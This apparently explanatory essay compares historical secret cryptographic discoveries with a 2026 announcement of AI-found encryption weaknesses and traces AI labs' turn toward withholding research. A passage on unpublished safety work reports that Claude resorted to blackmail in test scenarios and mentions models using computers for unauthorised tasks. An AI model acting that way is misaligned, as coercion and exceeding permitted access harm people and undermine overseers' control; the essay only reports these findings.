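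Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a method of public-key encryption in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, publishes the product and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it requires the primes, which are very hard to recover from the product. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson began working out how two people could agree on a secret key over a public line. GCHQ thought the methods were impractical on the computers of the day and did not use them.

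In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography and a method of key exchange. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in April 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

| Discovery | Insiders had it | Outsiders published it | Lead | Insiders disclosed it |
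|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | 1997 |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | 1997 |
| Key exchange | 1974 to August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to almost 3 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |

The lead is much shorter than the publication lag, which was almost 28 years for Ellis's idea. The lead slightly overstates the gap between the discoveries, because open researchers also need time to publish. Diffie had the same idea in 1975, about five years after Ellis. For key exchange, the lead is given as a range because Williamson didn't write up his discovery until three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper appeared.

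GCHQ's lead shrank because only a handful of people there worked on the problem, and almost four years passed between Ellis's paper and Cocks's. Although Diffie and Hellman came later, they also proposed digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. The papers GCHQ released do not contain that idea.

Outsiders had no sign before 1976 that any of this work existed, and afterwards they had only rumours. Bobby Inman, who ran the US National Security Agency (NSA) from 1977 to 1981, claimed that his agency had known about public-key cryptography first. Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 after hearing that GCHQ had discovered it earlier, but Ellis would say very little. The claims were broadly right, but nobody outside could check them, and it is easy to claim an earlier discovery of something already in print.

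### The unexplained tables in DES

In the mid-1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Bureau of Standards published the whole algorithm in March 1975, including eight tables of numbers, called S-boxes, that the cipher uses to scramble data. But IBM and the NSA, which had advised on the design, would not explain how they had chosen the numbers. The key was only 56 bits long, although an earlier IBM cipher had used 128.

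Hellman, Diffie and several colleagues examined the S-boxes in 1976 and found structure that random tables would not have. They thought some of it was meant to strengthen the cipher, but some seemed to weaken it. Many critics suspected that the NSA had built in a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the agency could exploit. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the NSA had persuaded IBM that the shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes. The committee found no trapdoor, but it published only a summary, so critics remained suspicious.

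The explanation came from open research in 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method for attacking ciphers of this type. It worked well on several other ciphers but poorly on DES, and most changes to the S-boxes made DES weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM design team, confirmed that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM had kept its reasons secret because explaining them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. The NSA was at least 16 years ahead of open research, but Coppersmith's account does not establish when the agency first knew of the attack.

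The critics had noticed a real clue, but they could not use it to tell which explanation was right. The NSA would have refused to explain the tables whether it had planted a trapdoor or was hiding a defence. If, for example, a refusal had a probability of 0.9 under each hypothesis, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and someone who started out undecided between the two should have stayed undecided. The structure in the tables was better evidence that the designers knew something unpublished, which both hypotheses imply.

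The critics judged the key length more accurately, because they could assess it without secret information. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day by trying every possible key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

These leads, which range from a few months to 16 years, are a biased sample of secret discoveries. We can calculate a lead only if outsiders eventually make the same discovery and insiders then admit they had it first. If an agency has a result that nobody else has found, its lead is still growing and does not appear in the table.

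### The joint statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted the same statement, which says that their researchers "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld nearly all details of the discovery.

The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, rather than programming mistakes that a software update could fix. According to them, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers, and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They are also moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, a change that had been several years away.

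They do not name the algorithms or the models, and they say they are not publishing their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They also do not say how much weaker the algorithms are, what an attack would cost, how much of the work the models did, or whether the two companies found the same weaknesses.

The recommended remedy, however, is to move to the post-quantum standards, which replace public-key algorithms, the family that began with Ellis. If that move solves the problem, the affected algorithms are probably in that family.

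Outsiders cannot check the claim as they could check Anthropic's earlier work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A modest speed-up is harder to verify. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts must still check that it proves the right statement.

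A lab that had completely broken an algorithm could prove it without revealing how, for example by solving a public challenge. Neither company did so, which could mean that the weaknesses are only partial. But the lack of a proof is weak evidence of this, because a proof would also have identified the algorithm.

### What governments and the press added

Three US government agencies had already said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. On 5 December, the companies confirmed that the agencies had been referring to their findings.

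The best corroboration came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether quantum computers were involved. The centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its confirmation is not fully independent, but it is stronger evidence than the companies' word alone.

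NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that NIST was probably referring to theoretical work that Anthropic published on 30 November on lattices, the mathematics behind those standards. If so, NIST's statement is little evidence about the withheld findings, which Anthropic and OpenAI say are unrelated to the lattice work.

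Outsiders tried to identify the algorithms from the NSA's guidance, much as critics of DES had studied its tables. The NSA tells operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems, including most elliptic curves, which many websites and messaging apps use to set up secure connections. It accepts larger curves and RSA as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that the common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, agreed that some curves no longer seemed strong enough. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), he inferred that AI systems had probably made no progress on factoring, whose difficulty protects RSA.

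Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curves and RSA with long keys, so Hurst would have expected the same list with or without a new attack. If Hurst is right, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for the S-boxes.

Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now permits a widely available combination of old and new algorithms that it had previously advised against. Old habits cannot explain this change, but it is better evidence that the agency is in a hurry than that any particular curve is weak.

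Leaks soon added to these deductions. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one common 256-bit curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. That supports Valsorda's conclusion but not the reasoning from the list. Even someone who had been briefed was a poor guide to the details. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said after a briefing that people should assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. He then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

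Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA found the attack first. In 2015 the agency dropped a 256-bit curve from the algorithms it approved for classified information but kept a larger one. It was worried about quantum computers at the time, but a quantum computer able to break the smaller curve would not have to be much bigger to break the larger one. If Wang is right, the NSA was at least 11 years ahead, which would be plausible given its lead on differential cryptanalysis. But the reason for its choice is still unclear, as it was with the S-boxes in 1976. The agency might have dropped the curve just to gain a wider safety margin, and Whitehouse called the discovery new.

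Press reports also hint at the date. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and one said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds that the NSA was considering security clearances for such research and a right to see important findings first. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) says the NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause. If the discovery did prompt a pause at Anthropic in October, the company knew about it at least five weeks before the joint statement.

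### What it implies about the unreleased models

By the autumn of 2026, unreleased models at two labs were good enough to help researchers find new weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. Anthropic withheld its serious result and published only harmless ones. It said in July that its attacks did not affect any production systems, and the lattice work in November had no practical consequences either. Someone judging the models by these papers would have concluded that they could find interesting results but nothing that mattered for cryptography in use.

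Two labs succeeded, which suggests that the ability does not depend on one company's special technique. The companies say they found the weaknesses separately, but they do not say whether either knew of the other's progress. If one had heard that the other had found something, the evidence would be weaker. OpenAI has started work on a problem after such a rumour before.

It is unclear how much the models did by themselves. According to the joint statement, researchers found the weaknesses while testing models. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), an Associated Press story, credits the models instead. A model might have produced the whole argument or supplied one step to an expert who had already worked on the problem for months. The companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from "helping to develop new attacks", which fits either possibility.

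Outsiders also can't tell which models the researchers were testing, or how far ahead of the public models those were. A model that was unreleased at the time of the discovery may have been released since. The result is a poor guide to other abilities. A system that proposes many attacks can be useful in cryptography even if most of them fail, because researchers can often test whether an attack works. In much other research, it is harder to tell a good idea from a bad one.

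### Silence, a clue and an announcement

| What outsiders could tell | GCHQ, before 1976 | DES, before 1990 | Joint statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a secret discovery | No | They suspected it | Yes |
| What it concerned | No | The S-boxes | Public-key cryptography, probably |
| When insiders made it | No | Before March 1975 | "In recent months" |
| How it worked | No | No | No |

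An announcement without a method is the most informative of the three, but readers have to take it on trust. The companies had a commercial reason to make their models sound powerful. But they also moved an expensive migration to an earlier date, and government agencies with access to secret information supported the claim. Inman's remarks about public-key cryptography had no comparable support, and he made them after the discovery was public.

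Announcing a discovery can also shorten the discoverer's lead. GCHQ kept silent, so Diffie and Hellman got no help from it, and the S-boxes were too obscure a clue to lead anyone quickly to differential cryptanalysis. In 2026 researchers everywhere learned that there was something to find, and the NSA's guidance let them at least guess where to look. The agencies could hardly have avoided this, because they could not tell people to replace vulnerable algorithms without giving some idea of which ones.

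One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, a Chinese lab might have a model capable of the same discovery within about three months. That lead would be much shorter than most of those from the 1970s. But the lab might not publish the result either. The leads at GCHQ and IBM measure how long open researchers took to catch up, and another country's codebreakers could have made the same discoveries sooner and kept them secret.

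## How AI labs moved from open papers to withheld ones

AI companies, unlike GCHQ, published much of their best work for about a decade before they began to hold it back, so outsiders can compare what the labs release now with what they used to release.

### The transformer paper

In June 2017 eight researchers working at Google posted "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all of today's language models. The paper includes nearly everything a rival would need to build one: the equations, the number of layers, the training settings and the names of the public collections of translated sentences used for training. The larger model had 213 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors. Google also released the code. A university group could check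 the results, and OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model a year later.

This openness helped companies hire. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, reports that companies had spent a decade luring academics by offering higher pay and promising to let them keep publishing.

Google also gave up less by publishing "Attention Is All You Need" than it seems in hindsight. In 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate sentences, and there was no chatbot market for Google to consider. The paper is a good standard for how much detail an AI company can publish, but people remember it only because it became so important, so it is a poor guide to what share of its work Google published in those years.

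### Google and OpenAI change course, 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed how valuable that market could be. In May 2023 The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff in February that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. Until then Dean had run the department rather like a university. Under such a rule, the delay before publication depends on how long the product takes, so outsiders can't correct for it by assuming a fixed lag. Results that don't go into a product may not be published at all.

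OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The technical report ran to about 100 pages, but OpenAI wrote that it would not give details of the model's architecture or size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, how the dataset was built or the training method. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point and that safety would become more important later.

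OpenAI had been much more forthcoming about GPT-3 three years earlier.

| | Transformer (Google, 2017) | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full description | Description, partly by reference to GPT-2 | "Transformer-style" |
| Parameters | 65 million and 213 million | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Training data | Public datasets | Named sources and their proportions | Public and licensed data, no details |
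| Computing power | Eight processors for up to 3.5 days | Total given | Withheld |
| Training code | Released | Not released | Not released |

Most of the GPT-4 report covers the model's test results, but one passage was useful to rivals. OpenAI's researchers had predicted GPT-4's final pretraining loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. They published the curve and the type of formula they had fitted, but scaled the axis so that GPT-4's computing power equals 1. A rival could learn that such forecasts work for very large models, which is worth knowing before paying for a training run, but not how large OpenAI's run had been.

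OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. The company said it spent those months testing the model and making it safer, and there is no particular reason to doubt that. But ChatGPT ran on an older model when it launched in November, so anyone who thought it was the best OpenAI could do was about three months behind. They could correct the mistake only in March, when OpenAI gave the training date.

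Withholding had become normal by February 2024, when Albergotti reported that the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. When Albergotti asked one major company's CEO whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the CEO "looked at me like I was crazy". Google had shared little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Albergotti counted Meta as the only exception, because it still published its research and let almost anyone use its Llama models. Later that year OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, without explaining how it had trained the model.

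### The embargo at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times, drawing on seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the story's opening. "Strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind barred some papers outright, according to ITdaily's summary of the same story, *Gemini Above All*. One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

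DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider field (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). It also said that it still published hundreds of papers a year, which is compatible with what the researchers described.

Suppose a lab finishes 400 papers a year at an even pace, and 40 of them are strategic. If it begins a six-month embargo on strategic papers on 1 January, it will publish 380 papers that year, 5% fewer than usual. From the next year it will publish 400 again, with each strategic paper delayed by six months. If the lab instead withheld all its strategic papers permanently, it could still truthfully say that it published hundreds of papers a year.

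### Which papers DeepMind held back

Three former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and papers that made Gemini look bad compared with other models. DeepMind also held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

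Outsiders who don't see the innovations a lab withholds will think it is less advanced than it is, but the papers they do see still describe the work in them fairly. Suppressing unflattering results instead skews the published record toward good news.

DeepMind's researchers might compare Gemini with a rival on 20 tasks, find that it wins ten and loses ten, and write a paper about each task. If the lab dropped half the papers at random, readers would see about five wins and five losses and correctly conclude that the models were level. If it instead blocked only eight of the losses, readers would have 12 papers rather than ten, but they would see ten wins and two losses and wrongly conclude that Gemini wins five times out of six. Someone who knew that the lab had blocked four-fifths of the losses could multiply the two published losses by five to get the true number, but outsiders don't know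 the fraction.

Blocking papers on OpenAI's weaknesses has the opposite effect, making OpenAI look better, so it is unclear which company the published record favours. It is clearer that DeepMind's papers will make language models in general look more reliable than its own researchers found them to be. Readers are therefore likely to underestimate the lab's methods and overestimate its products.

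### What the counts of papers show

Several research groups have tried to measure the decline in publishing. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, including 1,178 on safety and reliability. About 2,500 of the 9,439 papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about 6,900 from six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", then credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

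By this count, Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google) produced 969 papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues note that it may have been deliberately withholding papers, and that it was also changing from a pure research lab into one with a product.

However, output also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The universities had no commercial embargo, and their researchers were unlikely to be losing interest in language models in 2024. Some of the fall may therefore come from the data, for instance if the database was slow to add recent papers. DeepMind's drop was the largest, so withholding could well explain part of it, but the count does not show how much.

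The database, OpenAlex, has other gaps. It contained no papers from Anthropic, so the team gathered Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from their websites, including research blog posts. The team did not do this for Meta, whose total of 64 is probably too low. The full version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, also seems to be missing. Adding it would raise OpenAI's count by less than 2%, but it described much of the method later used for ChatGPT, and few papers told outsiders more about what the company was doing.

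Two other studies follow people instead of companies. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, but industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. They also compared researchers who left a university for industry with similar researchers who moved from one university to another. Three years after the move, those who went to industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group, and obtained 530% more patents.

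The 65% is a poor measure of secrecy at frontier labs. The moves happened between 2004 and 2018, mostly when AI companies were proud of their papers. "Industry" covers every employer other than a university, including hospitals, and many of these people probably published less because publishing was not the focus of their new jobs. The patents also disclose research, because an application has to explain the invention and usually becomes public 18 months after filing. Google, for example, both published and patented the transformer.

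Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, looked more narrowly at six big technology firms: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. They studied the careers of 150,000 computer scientists. Five years after the move, people who joined these firms were publishing 57% fewer papers, and 46% fewer AI papers, than people who took tenure-track university jobs. They estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result. They caution that people may publish unusually many papers just before such a move to get hired, in which case the later drop would partly be a return to normal.

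Miserocchi and colleagues also found that researchers who joined the big firms went on to produce more highly cited AI papers, even as their total output fell. Fewer papers can contain more of what other researchers want to know. But Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that big companies still published many papers while being less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked. Paper counts don't measure how much a lab discloses, since the transformer paper and the GPT-4 report each count as one paper.

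### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose. It uses 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals the wages it pays to people who label data.

| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Where the information came from |
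|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | A search of public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 or 41 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own search for six |

In the first edition of the index, Meta's Llama 2 scored highest and Amazon's Titan Text scored lowest, with 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators about six months later. The mean score rose by 21 points, but the researchers had begun asking companies for information, and companies could disclose something new in response. Outsiders did learn more, but the rise does not show that the companies would have volunteered the information.

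*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the mean score then fell to 40, while the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives 41. This time the researchers had changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, so some companies could have lost points without becoming more secretive.

Changes in rank are easier to interpret, because every company in an edition was scored on the same indicators. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place to fifth and sixth, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Less than two years earlier, Albergotti had described Meta as the only company that remained open.

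The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report to the researchers also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero for information about their models, such as size and architecture. OpenAI first withheld these details for GPT-4, and by the end of 2025 withholding them was normal.

The Index is more useful than a count of papers, but it doesn't measure how much a lab reveals about its progress. Most of the indicators concern models that are already on sale and how the company makes and sells them. IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, but its disclosures reveal little about the most capable models because IBM doesn't make them. Anthropic could come second among the long-standing six while keeping its capabilities research private.

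### Why labs still publish

Recruitment is probably the strongest reason for labs to publish. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes rejected papers and referees' scores, so they could compare accepted authors with rejected authors whose papers had scored about as well. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big firms by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. If employers find talent by reading papers, researchers who agree to stop publishing become less visible to future employers and may want higher pay in return. By 2021, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities.

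DeepMind may have lost some recruits over its publication restrictions. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires by major AI labs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, according to figures that Nolan obtained from the data company Zeki. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But current and former employees also cited rivals' pay, shares in companies about to go public, and low morale. A quarter of those who left in the latest year went to Anthropic, and 14% went to OpenAI. Neither is known for publishing its best methods, so most of these leavers can't have gone there for the freedom to publish.

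A lab can also build a reputation with few papers. In the dataset of Strauss and colleagues, OpenAI's 64 papers average 278 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Strauss and colleagues say that research on alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend, helped bring Anthropic and OpenAI to prominence.

Labs can also influence policy through research. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which discussed registration, safety standards and licences for the most capable models. Strauss and colleagues argue that company research also affects which risks other people pay attention to. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation, although the universities' share was only 6%.

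A lab can achieve all this without publishing the methods it relies on most. To impress job candidates, it needs good papers by people they would like to work with, though these could be on a neighbouring subject, and to impress regulators it needs papers about risks. Neither kind of paper is written for outsiders who want to know how fast the lab is progressing.

### Safety research that stays internal

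Some researchers argue that labs withhold part of their safety research for commercial reasons, even though much of it would do little to help a rival build a more capable model. Business customers want reliable models, so a technique that stops a model from using a company's computers for unauthorised tasks, for example, could be a selling point. Publishing a failure may also attract bad press or a regulator's interest. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, many news stories treated this as a fault specific to Claude. A lab that had found the same behaviour but not published it would have avoided that coverage.

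The evidence that labs leave safety work unpublished is better than the evidence about why. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work had not been published. A former policy researcher there said that getting approval to publish had become harder over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. If that is typical, the published papers will lead outsiders to overestimate how many known problems have solutions. A prominent Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if it hurt the company commercially, but that not everything was published.

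Most unpublished work probably goes unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model, and many results are too small or inconclusive to be worth the effort. Publishing some findings, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, would help attackers. It can also be hard to tell whether a result counts as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began as a way to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A lab that discovered something similar today could sincerely doubt whether publishing it would make the world safer.

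Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and some of the harms are the same in all of them. Other teams repeat work that a lab has already done, and competitors may release models without a safeguard that exists elsewhere. Self-driving car companies also share little crash data. When Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) investigated why, they found that the companies regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage.

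Labs share some of what they know privately. They set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly for this purpose, and its members have agreed to exchange some information about threats and vulnerabilities. Researchers also talk to friends at other labs and change jobs often. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and was a leader of the Gemini project, left Google for OpenAI. Rivals may therefore know much more about a lab's unpublished work than governments or university researchers do.

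## OpenAI's o1: what earlier papers gave away about an undisclosed method

When OpenAI announced o1, the first widely released reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the training method secret. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published research on related ideas, and journalists had reported on a secret OpenAI project. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results. We can therefore compare what outsiders could have foreseen, what they guessed after the announcement, and what turned out to work.

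### Marking every step of a solution

In May 2023, two months after withholding the training method from its GPT-4 report, OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), a detailed paper on mathematical reasoning. The paper compared two kinds of reward model (a model that scores another model's answers). An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right, so it also learns to give high scores to bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. A process reward model learns from a judgement on each step.

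Lightman and colleagues built and tested their process reward model as follows:

1. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, with one step on each line.
2. People marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.
3. The reward model learned to predict these labels.
4. To score a new solution, the researchers multiplied together the model's estimates of the probability that each step was correct.
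5. For each test problem, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and the researchers submitted the one with the highest score.

A single doubtful step greatly lowers a solution's score under this rule. A solution whose steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.16, while one with three steps at 0.8 scores 0.51.

The method solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exam questions that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, choosing answers with the process reward model was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. By December 2023, outside researchers had included the technique in a survey of ways to improve models after training, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

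These experiments did not use the scores to train GPT-4. Lightman and colleagues called doing so with reinforcement learning "a natural next step", but wrote that it was "intentionally not the focus of this work". A reader could reasonably guess that OpenAI was already trying it. The company published no account of such training on a large scale before o1, but it could have had reason not to publish whether the training succeeded or failed.

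The paper also mentioned a 2022 study of grade-school mathematics, which had found that outcome rewards, a simpler approach, worked about as well as process rewards. Lightman and colleagues thought process rewards would work better with more data. Their own results supported this, but only for choosing among finished solutions.

### Q*

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery. According to the story, which RNZ carried as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. Given "vast computing resources", the new model could reportedly solve math problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify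 what the model could do.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* collected further details from other outlets. The Information named Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor as the researchers behind Q*, said they had built on work by Ilya Sutskever, and reported that a demonstration had been circulating inside the company for weeks. It also reported that in 2021 Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero to give a language model more time and computing power to answer. A source told The Verge that the board had never received the letter.

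Many readers guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, with A*, a classic search algorithm. The report about GPT-Zero was a better clue because it described what the researchers were trying to do.

The researchers' names were useful too. Sutskever co-wrote "Let's Verify Step by Step", so a reader could connect the paper with Q* well before o1. A later TechCrunch article made more connections visible. According to Kowatek's repost, titled *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, the paper's first author, Hunter Lightman, had worked on MathGen, a team that taught models to solve high school competition problems. According to All Global News' rewrite, Daniel Selsam, whom the paper thanks for help with its training data, went on to lead a team whose work contributed to o1.

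### Spending more computation on the answer

Google DeepMind published the third major clue in August 2024, a month before o1. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, asked how best to use extra computing power when a model is answering a question, rather than when it is being trained. They tested four methods on competition mathematics:

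- In best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions and a process reward model picks one.
- In beam search, the reward model intervenes earlier. With 16 beams and a width of four, the model writes 16 first steps, keeps the best four, writes four continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete.
- Lookahead search also runs each candidate a few steps ahead before scoring it.
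- In sequential revision, a specially trained model reads its previous attempts and writes a better one.

Revision worked slightly better than writing the same number of independent solutions. But the model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the researchers still needed a way to choose among the attempts. The best method depended on how hard the question was, and by choosing it accordingly, they could match best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. Extra computation at answer time could help a small model beat one about 14 times larger on questions the small model sometimes got right, but it made very little difference on the hardest questions.

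Lookahead search, the most elaborate method, generally did worse than the other search methods given the same amount of computation. Beam search often did worse than best-of-N when both had a lot of computation, probably because a stronger search is better at finding wrong solutions that the reward model scores too highly. In some cases, the stronger search produced repetitive steps that added nothing.

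From this work, outsiders could learn early on that a leading lab took answer-time computation seriously and that search might be combined with process rewards. The work came from a different company, so it did not leak OpenAI's method.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which consisted mostly of test results. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics exam.

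| How OpenAI obtained o1's answer | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 74% |
| Majority vote among 64 attempts | 83% |
| Best of 1,000 attempts, according to a learned scoring function | 93% |

These scores were for the full o1. Customers could not check the main result because the version OpenAI released that day was o1-preview, which solved 45% with one attempt.

OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, one showing it rising with more reinforcement learning and the other with more time on each question. Both charts plot computing power on a logarithmic scale without amounts, so rivals could see that adding more helped in both cases but not how much OpenAI had used.

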